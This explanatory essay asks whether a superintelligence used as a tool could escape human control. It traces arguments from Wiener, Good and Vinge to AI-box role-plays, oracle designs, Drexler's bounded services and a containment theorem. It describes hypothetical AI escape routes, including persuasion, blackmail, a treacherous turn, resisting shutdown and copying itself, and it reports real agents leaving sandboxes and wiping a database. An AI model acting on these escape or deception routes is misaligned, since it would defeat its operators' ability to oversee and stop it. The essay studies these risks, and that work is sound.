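# Whether a superintelligence used as a tool could escape human control, and how likely a sudden loss of control would be

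## What escaping control would mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Some researchers argue that such a system could escape its operators' control, even if they had built it only as a tool, and determine humanity's future before anyone could respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes disagreement about this risk. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

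The two sides of this debate often use the same words to mean different things. For example, a pharmaceutical company might ask a highly capable AI system to design a drug against a resistant infection. The company is the system's operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an AI system and has the right to direct or stop it. How much could go wrong depends heavily on how the company sets up the system.

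### From answering questions to taking actions

Suppose the company begins cautiously. A chemist describes the bacterium, and the system returns a molecule and a way of making it, then does nothing until somebody asks another question. This makes the system an oracle, which the journal article *Thinking inside the box* defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The company can also contain the system in a restricted computing environment, often called a sandbox, with no route to the internet or to the company's other machines. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) combines the two ideas in a "boxed" system that can influence the outside only through a single channel for its answers. That channel stays open however strong the containment is, so the system still affects the world if the chemist makes the molecule.

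Tool AI is a looser term for any system that only computes and reports, leaving every action to a person. *Tool AI*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, credits the phrase to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. A program that ranks ten thousand molecules every night and shows a chemist the table is also a tool in this sense, though nobody asks it questions.

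The company then gets impatient, so it connects the same system to the internet, gives it a budget, and tells it to find a drug and get it ready for animal testing. The system reads the literature, writes and runs simulations, orders compounds from a contract laboratory, and revises its plan based on the results. It has become an agent, which is a system that takes actions by itself, over many steps, to reach a goal.

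The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that engineers build present-day agents by wrapping a general-purpose AI model in software called scaffolding, which gives it memory, a web browser and the means to operate a computer. The model produces a plan and a first action, the scaffolding carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. As of December 2026, such agents work alone or in large teams, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An oracle can become an agent without any change to the model, because the two differ in the surrounding software and in what the operators permit. A company can make this change in an afternoon.

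### Misaligned systems that people still control

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims its operators did not intend. "Aims" here means the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about, and implies nothing about consciousness or desire. Operators may specify the goal badly. If the company scores molecules by how strongly they bind in a simulator, the system may find molecules that score well because of the simulator's errors but do nothing for a patient. A system may also learn the wrong goal from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

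A drug-design system that exploits flaws in its simulator is misaligned, but the chemist can still switch it off. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might also keep a misaligned system under control.

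Uuk and colleagues borrow four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Suppose a company asks a system for something that kills a bacterium. Under explicit control, the system follows the order literally and could answer with bleach. Under implicit control, it also uses common sense, which rules out killing the patient. Under intention-based control, it works out what the company probably wants, such as a tablet that the company can afford to make. Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes the company would approve, and might book the clinical trial without asking. Giving the system more latitude avoids absurdly literal results but makes its next action harder to predict.

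All four kinds concern control over the machine. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) instead define control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a company that can shut down its drug-design agent at will, but no longer employs anyone able to design a drug, still controls the agent but has lost control over drug design, which is what it cared about.

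### Breaches people can repair, and losses they cannot

For this argument, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter, and cannot regain that ability. Official definitions differ on the last condition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not clearly require the loss to be permanent. The International AI Safety Report's definition covers only cases with "no clear path to regaining control".

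The two wordings differ greatly. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped an entire production database despite instructions not to change anything. That was arguably a loss of control under the EU wording, but clearly not under the other. A forecaster who gives a probability for "loss of control" without choosing between the two could mean something that has already happened or the end of human self-government.

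Suppose the drug agent runs in a sandbox and reaches a server outside it. Six hours later the company notices the odd traffic, cuts the connection, withdraws the agent's access and fixes the fault. Containment failed, but the company is in charge again. Some of the harm may last, such as the leak of a patient file. When AI agents left their sandboxes in 2026, in the incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face among others, people kept the ability to stop them.

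Suppose instead that copies of the agent are running on machines nobody can identify, and that the agent can block every attempt to shut them down. The first hour of this escape might have looked the same as in the previous case, but here people no longer have an effective way to stop the agent.

Much of the literature falls between these cases. Stix and colleagues sort scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it begins). They call the mild, easily contained cases deviation. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at enormous cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. They drew 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost, and four of those 12 end in extinction.

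This vocabulary is useful, but it is weaker as measurement because Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both scales. Their chart therefore cannot distinguish a terrible disaster that people stop quickly from a milder one that they can never stop, which is the distinction that matters here. They also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, but a future in which people live in comfort and can never again overrule the machines would still be a loss of control.

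### Sudden and gradual loss

Sudden loss of control happens within hours to months, through a distinct event. Gradual loss takes years and comes from growing dependence, as when drug companies, then hospitals, then regulators hand their decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. The military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule, six months after Allende's party had increased its share of the vote. The paper compares gradual loss to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which happened after trading had been handed over to algorithms over several years. One large sell order, and the automated selling that followed it, erased almost $1 trillion from the US stock market, which fell and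 rebounded in under half an hour. Neither loss was permanent, since the market recovered and the dictatorship ended after 17 years, so the analogies illustrate how control can be lost but not whether it could be lost permanently.

Writers on gradual loss of control also disagree about how it ends. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes vulnerabilities that accumulate until a trigger point, when control is lost. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how control can be lost without such a moment, through drift, dependency and the steady displacement of people from the systems that govern collective life.

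How quickly control is lost is a separate question from who causes the loss. A loss is active when AI systems work against human oversight and passive when people cede control themselves; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. An active loss can be gradual, since a system could undermine its operators over many years. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a fast loss that it classes as accidental, in which many AI systems interact too quickly for people to step in. It recommends something like a circuit-breaker for accidents, and escalating countermeasures where a system is intentionally undermining human control.

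### The argument in four steps

The argument about an escaping superintelligence concerns a loss of control that is both sudden and active. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a scenario would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The report counts the ability to resist human attempts to regain control as one of the capabilities, but it is clearer as a separate step because so much of the dispute is about regaining control.

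1. The system is capable enough. Chemistry would not get the drug agent very far. It would need to carry out long plans despite obstacles, evade monitoring, recognise when it is in a test, persuade people, and maintain copies of itself. The main disagreement here is whether AI systems will reach that level and how soon, and a good part of it turns on how much AI can speed up AI research.

2. Its aims differ from its operators'. The company wants a drug, and the system is pursuing something else, or pursuing the drug in a way the company would forbid. People disagree about whether training tends to produce such aims, and about instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a capable agent reason to keep running, gain resources and avoid being changed. They disagree as well about whether tests would reveal the problem, given the possibility of a treacherous turn, in which a system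 behaves well while weak and acts against its operators once it is strong enough to succeed.

3. It gets an opportunity to act beyond their reach. The agent with a budget and an internet connection has more openings than the oracle in its sandbox. This is where proposals to keep AI a mere tool apply. The dispute is over whether operators could confine a superintelligence to answering questions, whether its answers alone would give it enough influence, and whether companies and governments in competition would accept the restriction.

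4. It secures its position before they can respond. The agent gets out on Monday, and by the time anyone understands what has happened no available countermeasure works. Here the main disagreement is about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff lasting days would leave people little time to notice and might put one system far ahead of everything else. Over a decade they could learn from earlier failures, and other AI systems of similar strength might help them.

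Every step has to hold, so the probability of a sudden loss by this route is a product:

P(loss) = P(capable) × P(misaligned, given capable) × P(opportunity, given both) × P(secures its position, given all three)

Assigning 50% to every step, purely for illustration, gives a result of about 6%, while assigning 90% gives about 66%. Moderate differences of opinion about each step therefore produce a very large difference in the conclusion. The "given" clauses also matter, because a system able to deceive its monitors is probably also better at finding openings and resisting shutdown. Someone who judges each step separately, with today's systems in mind, and then multiplies will therefore tend to get too low a figure.

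The product covers only one route to loss of control. A person could also instruct a system to undermine human control, or deliberately release a highly agentic one. Stix and colleagues add malfunctions that involve no misalignment, which they expect could still occur even after researchers solve the alignment problem. Gradual loss of control requires neither a system with hostile aims nor a particular day on which a system escapes.

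## Early warnings about machines too fast to stop, 1951 to 1993

Writers feared that machines would take over long before anyone gave a reason to think it could happen quickly. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become the inferior race "in the course of ages" and called for the destruction of every machine, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Between 1951 and 1993 four mathematicians, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, came to expect a much faster takeover.

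### Turing's prediction

In 1951 Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He questioned the common claim that nobody can make a machine to think for them, and discussed how a machine might learn, for instance from a teacher who presses one key for pleasure and another for pain.

Turing thought that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control "at some stage", an outcome Butler had raised in the novel *Erewhon*.

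Turing gave very little argument here. Long life and conversation might make machines more capable, but he did not explain how that ability would turn into control, or why the machines would use it against anyone.

### Wiener's machine that finishes first

Nine years later Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described how people could lose control of a machine less intelligent than themselves. His *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) appears to be the earliest full statement of the idea that a tool can escape its users' control through speed alone.

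Wiener began the article by disputing the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was checkers (draughts). A simple program gives numerical weights to things like the value and mobility of the pieces, scores each legal move, and plays the one with the highest score. A learning program also goes back over the record between games and works out which weights best fit the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

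Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but their criticism could come too late to matter. A machine can complete its task before anyone has worked out how it is doing it, just as a car can hit a wall before the driver has reacted to seeing it. This can happen even if the machine is not clever, and Wiener thought the human brain was still far better at the higher kinds of reasoning.

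An off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory set to maximum output can stop the machinery whenever he likes, but he still goes bankrupt if he learns six months too late that he has a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy.

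The condition for keeping control can be written as an inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is irreversible

A faster machine leaves people less time to stop it before it does harm. A machine that learns its own strategy also takes people longer to understand. The owner of the bottle factory can't stop it in time even when it runs at quite modest speeds, because information reaches him so slowly.

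If people cannot correct a machine while it runs, the outcome depends on the purpose they gave it at the start. Wiener wrote that they had better be sure it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. Its programmers would have to train it on war games because they could not use real nuclear wars. If the scoring of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Another example was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

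Most of these examples fall short of a permanent loss of control. The bankrupt owner can still shut the factory, and only the war example ends in damage nobody can repair. A fairly obvious remedy is to slow the machine down or make it stop for inspection, and Wiener said that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance. But slowing a machine down makes it less useful.

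Wiener saw a similar conflict in slavery. Masters want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but he thought nobody could be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated less intelligent Roman owners. If he was right, tools become harder to control as they become more useful.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that its apparent intentions are its programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Unless it malfunctions, a machine puts out only what someone put in. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that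 the human will is an illusion.

Samuel was right that a machine can do all this without a will of its own, as Wiener's examples show. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's point therefore does not refute Wiener. A machine that faithfully carries out a bad instruction can still finish before the person who gave it has time to withdraw it.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, already questioned the claim that nothing new comes out of a machine, calling a version of it a cliché that had "begun to wear thin". He cited a program that proved the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle AOB with itself read backwards, BOA. The two are congruent because their sides match. Good thought some machine proofs were better than anything the programmers would have come up with. Machine learning has weakened Samuel's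 position further, since developers now specify a training procedure and get whatever behaviour it produces. For example, the agent in the coin experiment headed for the coin's old spot, although nobody had told it to.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and accused people who shared Wiener's outlook of blaming computers for human failings. Yet in the same drafts he said that computers are a million times faster than the brain, and he endorsed Wiener's earlier remark that the danger of machines lies in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Human failings carried out at that speed are very close to what Wiener was warning about in 1960.

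Wiener also put the blame on people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger of computers getting the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men thought people would be to blame for a disaster, but they disagreed about whether anyone could stop it in time.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener described machines that could play checkers or make bottles quickly. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered a machine whose task was to design machines. According to Muehlhauser, the mathematician John von Neumann had already said in 1949 that automata above a critical level of complexity could produce others more complex than themselves, and that this process could become "explosive".

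In his 1962 essay, Good suggested that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would all happen in 1978.

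The version everyone quotes is from three years later. Good (1965) devoted much of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* to a theory of how the brain works, and expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". He was not asking anyone to stop, since the first sentence says that human survival depends on building the machine early. The argument itself takes only a few lines:

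1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a definition, and it is close to that of a superintelligence.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors. Human intelligence would be left far behind.
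5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth follows only with a further premise about how difficult each improvement is. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor. If each later machine takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into two years. If each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements come first, ten generations take 1,023 years. The machines get better in both cases, but only the first is an explosion. A design also has to be built and tested, which takes materials and time however clever the designer is.

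Good knew that progress might stall. In 1962 he had considered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it did not. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that many people had since questioned Good's word "unquestionably". Economists and AI researchers now model the issue with equations and try to measure the terms.

Many quotations of the passage, including the one on the quotation site organism.earth, leave out the proviso in the fifth step. The proviso matters for control because Good made docility a condition of people being able to stop inventing, while the explosion in the fourth step can happen without it. To meet the proviso, the machine has to be more than obedient. It has to know how people could control it, tell them truthfully, and give them a method they can carry out. People who do not yet control the machine cannot easily check whether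 its advice on control is honest, so they would have to rely on it already being docile to learn how to keep it that way.

In 1962 Good called the machines "oracles" and wanted there eventually to be just one, run by the United Nations, but by 1970 he was explaining why people could not count on switching off the power. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the machine recommends who should operate it, suggests paying them well, and picks older men who do not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. Speed plays almost no part here. The machine first gains influence through recommendations that people choose to follow, so a system restricted to giving advice could begin the same way. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should that of politicians.

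### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the arguments about speed and self-improvement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had described the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

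Vinge mainly criticised a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then safely examine and use their results. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the dangerous models. He called physical confinement "intrinsically impractical".

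To show why, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The masters would take it because they keep the prisoner for advice.

At that ratio, an operator who spends an hour reading an answer gives the system about 114 years to plan its next one. A day gives it more than 2,700 years. This is Wiener's problem of two time scales, but here the slower human operator is trying to guard the faster system.

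A lot depends on the factor of a million, which the speed of electronics alone does not establish. Good used the same figure for the likely advantage of computers over the brain in pulse rate. But he also argued, in another line quoted on organism.earth, that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many operations at once. If a thought took a million times as many sequential steps in a machine as in a brain, the machine's faster components would not make it think any faster.

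Even if the million-fold advantage is real, it speeds up only the prisoner's thinking. News of the outside world still arrives at the masters' pace, so the prisoner may have a century to think about a single message without receiving any new information. If escape depends on a fact about the guards or the building that the prisoner does not know, more time to think may not help much.

Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach a human insight in a thousand years. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, and he considered it the better guide to what was coming. A strongly superhuman system might talk its way out of confinement without any advantage in speed. But the story of the prisoner gives little direct evidence about such a system, because it depends on readers picturing themselves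 in the house, and nobody can picture having that kind of mind.

The prisoner also keeps thinking while the masters are reading, but a computer program need not. An oracle that runs only while composing an answer has no time to think between questions, and its operators can limit how long it runs. Whether such limits would hold became one of the main questions in later work on confinement. Vinge's point about competition also applies to these limits, because a company that runs its system day and night will get more out of it than a rival that keeps switching its system off.

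## Proposals to keep AI a tool, 2000 to 2026

Vinge's prisoner escapes by giving his masters advice, so stronger walls would not have prevented it. Even if operators sealed off a superintelligence perfectly and let it only answer questions, safety would depend on what the answers led people to do and on whether the operators kept the restrictions once they started costing them money.

### The AI-box role-plays

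Some people told Yudkowsky that they would refuse to release a confined AI, whatever it said. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI in a private text chat. His opponent played the gatekeeper, who alone could let the AI out, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper held out for at least two hours. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. In 2008 he wrote that he had since played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

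After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to repeat it. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count as a win, and neither does persuading them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper can be as stubborn as they like, but they have to keep talking, can't consult friends, and must accept the AI player's account of how any test turned out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one that works within the story.

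Both players keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a transcript would insist the argument would never have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking whether a real system could have used the argument, or whether it worked only between those two players. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. Later players have reported wins for both sides. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, describes one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, while *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper let the AI out.

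The games show at most that some people who feel certain they would refuse are mistaken. A company could take precautions that the rules forbid, such as requiring two people to agree to any release and letting either of them end the conversation. But a superintelligence would probably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and it might have months instead of two hours. It could also use the blueprint, which the rules exclude. That exclusion makes sense in a game about persuasion, but people would build an oracle to get blueprints from it.

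### Answers that people have to act on

In their 2012 article *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reviewed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Even a perfectly contained oracle could use its answers to win its release, by feigning benevolence or by bribing or blackmailing people. It could also give a series of answers that each look harmless but whose effects eventually lead somebody to let it out.

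Operators can check some answers without acting on them. If they ask an oracle for the prime factors of a very large number, they can multiply the factors together to see whether it was right. To check a drug, they have to make the molecule and give it to somebody. A chemist can test it on cells and animals first, but she would miss a harm that appears only after five years of use. Oracles are most valuable for questions that people cannot answer themselves, and many of those answers are also hard to check.

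Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that an oracle might also influence which questions it gets. If it is scored on accuracy, it could steer its users towards easy questions or make the world easier to predict.

Armstrong and a co-author proposed two designs against this in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. One is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list that people wrote beforehand. If a company gives it ten candidate molecules and it names one, the answer carries little more than three bits of information, too few for a persuasive message or a hidden program. But the oracle can't suggest a molecule that nobody has thought of.

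The other design is a counterfactual oracle. Suppose health officials ask how many people will catch a resistant infection next winter. A high forecast would make them act, which would bring the number down, so the system could choose its forecast partly for its effect on the officials. To prevent this, a random device seals a small share of the answers, say 1%, before anyone reads them. With p as the probability of sealing, the system's reward is:

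- accuracy ÷ p, if the answer stays sealed
- 0, if somebody reads it

The expected reward is p × (accuracy ÷ p), which equals the accuracy of the sealed answers. The system gains nothing by influencing its readers, because it earns no reward when anyone reads its answer. The officials still get a forecast 99% of the time, but it is a forecast of what would happen if they did not read it.

This works for questions whose answers will become known anyway. It works less well for inventions, since nobody will synthesise a molecule from a proposal nobody has read, and without a test the proposal can't be scored for accuracy. The design also assumes that training produces a system that pursues the reward as written, but a misaligned system may have learned to pursue something else.

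### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky thought this whole discussion started from the wrong picture. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, for treating an oracle as an agent trapped in a box. The part of his critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* describes a program like Google Maps, which has no goal of its own and therefore no reason to trick anybody. He compared two kinds of program that begin in the same way:

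1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. A tool then reports that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always keep the two steps apart, and that most existing software already does. He therefore expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. If more data would help, the tool could report that, and people could collect it. The tool could also help improve itself, in a process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool. He accepted that somebody might build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, but thought the remedy was security against reckless people.

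Yudkowsky replied that the reporting step hides most of the difficulty. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning system might recommend a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, and people may be unable to confirm even how the protein folds. If they tell the system to give explanations they can understand, it has to model the reader and pick words that will produce a certain belief. If it scores explanations by how pleased the reader is, it will select for flattery. If it scores them by how accurate the reader's predictions are, it may prefer plans that make the reader's life more predictable.

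He also doubted that the first step could stay as simple as it is in Google Maps. By his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. A planner that outperforms humanity on such problems has to invent new methods, so its operators would be running an open-ended search for ideas rather than a scoring formula they understand.

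This reply shows that "just report the answer" is not yet a design, because somebody has to specify what makes one report better than another. It does not establish that a tool would deceive anyone, and Karnofsky's distinction still has some force, since people have a chance to notice a bad plan if the system does not execute it.

Even a perfectly honest tool might recommend that its controller make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool asked to find the best plan within its controller's resources, which include the AI itself. If a company asks for the quickest way to get a drug ready for animal testing, the correct answer may well be to connect the AI to the laboratory and let it run the project.

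### The pressure to remove the human

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that companies that use agents will outcompete companies that use tools, because agents are better at acting and also become more intelligent.

The first half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose a system takes nine days to design a molecule and a chemist takes one day to check it. Removing the chemist would save 10% of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If the system becomes 100 times faster, it finishes in about two hours, and the chemist's day accounts for 92% of the total. Removing her would then make the whole process 12 times faster. A company therefore has more to gain from removing the human check as the tool gets faster.

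People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

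The other half of the argument is that acting helps a system learn. A robot arm that moves at random almost never grips anything, so even a large dataset of its movements contains hardly any successes to learn from. A system that can try a movement, see the result and adjust will learn to grip much faster. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned by predicting human moves, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to only talk, so it can do whatever the tool does and possibly more.

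That proof compares the best possible systems and leaves out what it takes to build them. An agent has to learn when not to act, and its mistakes while learning can be serious. One reply to Gwern was that predicting static data is an extremely efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, so most of the intelligence would come from large models that take no actions while they learn. Modern language models did get much of their general ability from predicting text that people had already written. Gwern's economic argument still holds, though, because companies have strong reasons to let a model act once it has become capable this way.

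### Drexler's bounded services

Vinge's old opponent Eric Drexler returned to the question 26 years later with a different proposal, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get everything they want from superintelligence without building a single system that does everything. They would instead use a large collection of AI services, each performing a limited task with limited resources and then stopping. One of these services would develop new services.

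His main example of how a system can have broad knowledge without broad aims is translation. A superb translation system might need extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still end once the text was translated. Engineers optimising it for quality and efficiency would remove any computation that didn't help it translate, including any planning to stay switched on or gain resources.

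Drexler applied the same reasoning to Good's intelligence explosion. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing chips, searching for better network architectures and writing tests. Different services could automate each task, and progress could become very fast without any machine rewriting itself. Drexler thought an advanced AI industry could build a self-improving agent but wouldn't need one to advance. He expected that by the time anyone built one, the rest of the world would have AI security services strong enough to contain it.

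He also had an answer to Yudkowsky's worry about persuasive explanations. Suppose an advisory system chooses between two plans for a client. The better plan is worth 10 but the client has only a 50% chance of accepting it. The worse plan is worth 6, but the system can word it so attractively that the client has a 95% chance of accepting. There are two ways to score them:

- chance of acceptance × value gives 5 for the better plan and 5.7 for the worse one
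- value if the client carries out the plan gives 10 and 6

The first rule rewards manipulation, while the second leaves the client's decision out of the score, so attractive wording doesn't raise it. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour the first kind of system, since clients may prefer advice that appeals to them.

The main objection to Drexler's model is that general systems turned out to be cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $100 million to train a system from scratch for one task. Training systems for a thousand tasks would then cost $100 billion. Training one general model for $10 billion and adapting it to each task for $1 million would cost $11 billion. In practice, AI companies train a few very large "foundation models" and adapt them to many uses, so a flaw in one model can appear in thousands of services at once.

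The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, was sceptical of many of its conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). In a later comment, reprinted in the blog post *Open Thread 208*, Ngo said the disagreement centred on modularity. Drexler claims that systems made of separate modules won't be dangerously agentic, whereas Ngo expects systems to be unified.

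Some of Drexler's picture has held up better. Companies run enormous numbers of AI systems instead of one giant system, and developers can still train a model, freeze it and test the frozen version before release. But many buyers want more than a bounded service. An AI asked to make money by whatever means it can find, for example, has to be an open-ended agent.

### The theorem about containment

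Drexler's proposal relies heavily on testing systems before people use them. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues published a mathematical limit on such tests in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

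The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can do this in every case. If such a program, H, existed, one could write another program, C, that takes a program's code, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. When C is given its own code, it runs forever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if H's answer is "runs forever", so H is wrong about C in either case.

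Alfonseca and colleagues reduced this problem to the problem of detecting harm:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can read any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I for which somebody wants to know whether T stops. Assume that running T harms nobody by itself.
3. Write a new program, W, which first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms people.
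4. W harms people if T stops, and does not if T runs forever.
5. Give W to Harm. Its verdict reveals whether T stops.

This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could be a program that tests the even numbers one after another and stops at the first exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. To judge W, the harm checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true. This difficulty does not depend on W's intelligence, since W could be twenty lines long.

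The theorem therefore rules out only a single procedure that gives a correct yes or no for every possible program, which is much less than the title suggests. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, just as they can tell, without solving the halting problem, that a program that prints "hello" and ends will stop. A checker could also have a third verdict, "can't tell", and operators could run only the programs it approves. It would reject many harmless programs, but it need never approve a dangerous one. The proof also depends on the possibility that a program runs forever, which operators could remove by stopping every run after an hour.

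Step 3 also has a gap if the theorem is meant to apply to sandboxes. W has to be able to harm people once T stops, but containment is meant to remove that ability. The theorem is about predicting what a program will do, and a sandbox can work without any prediction.

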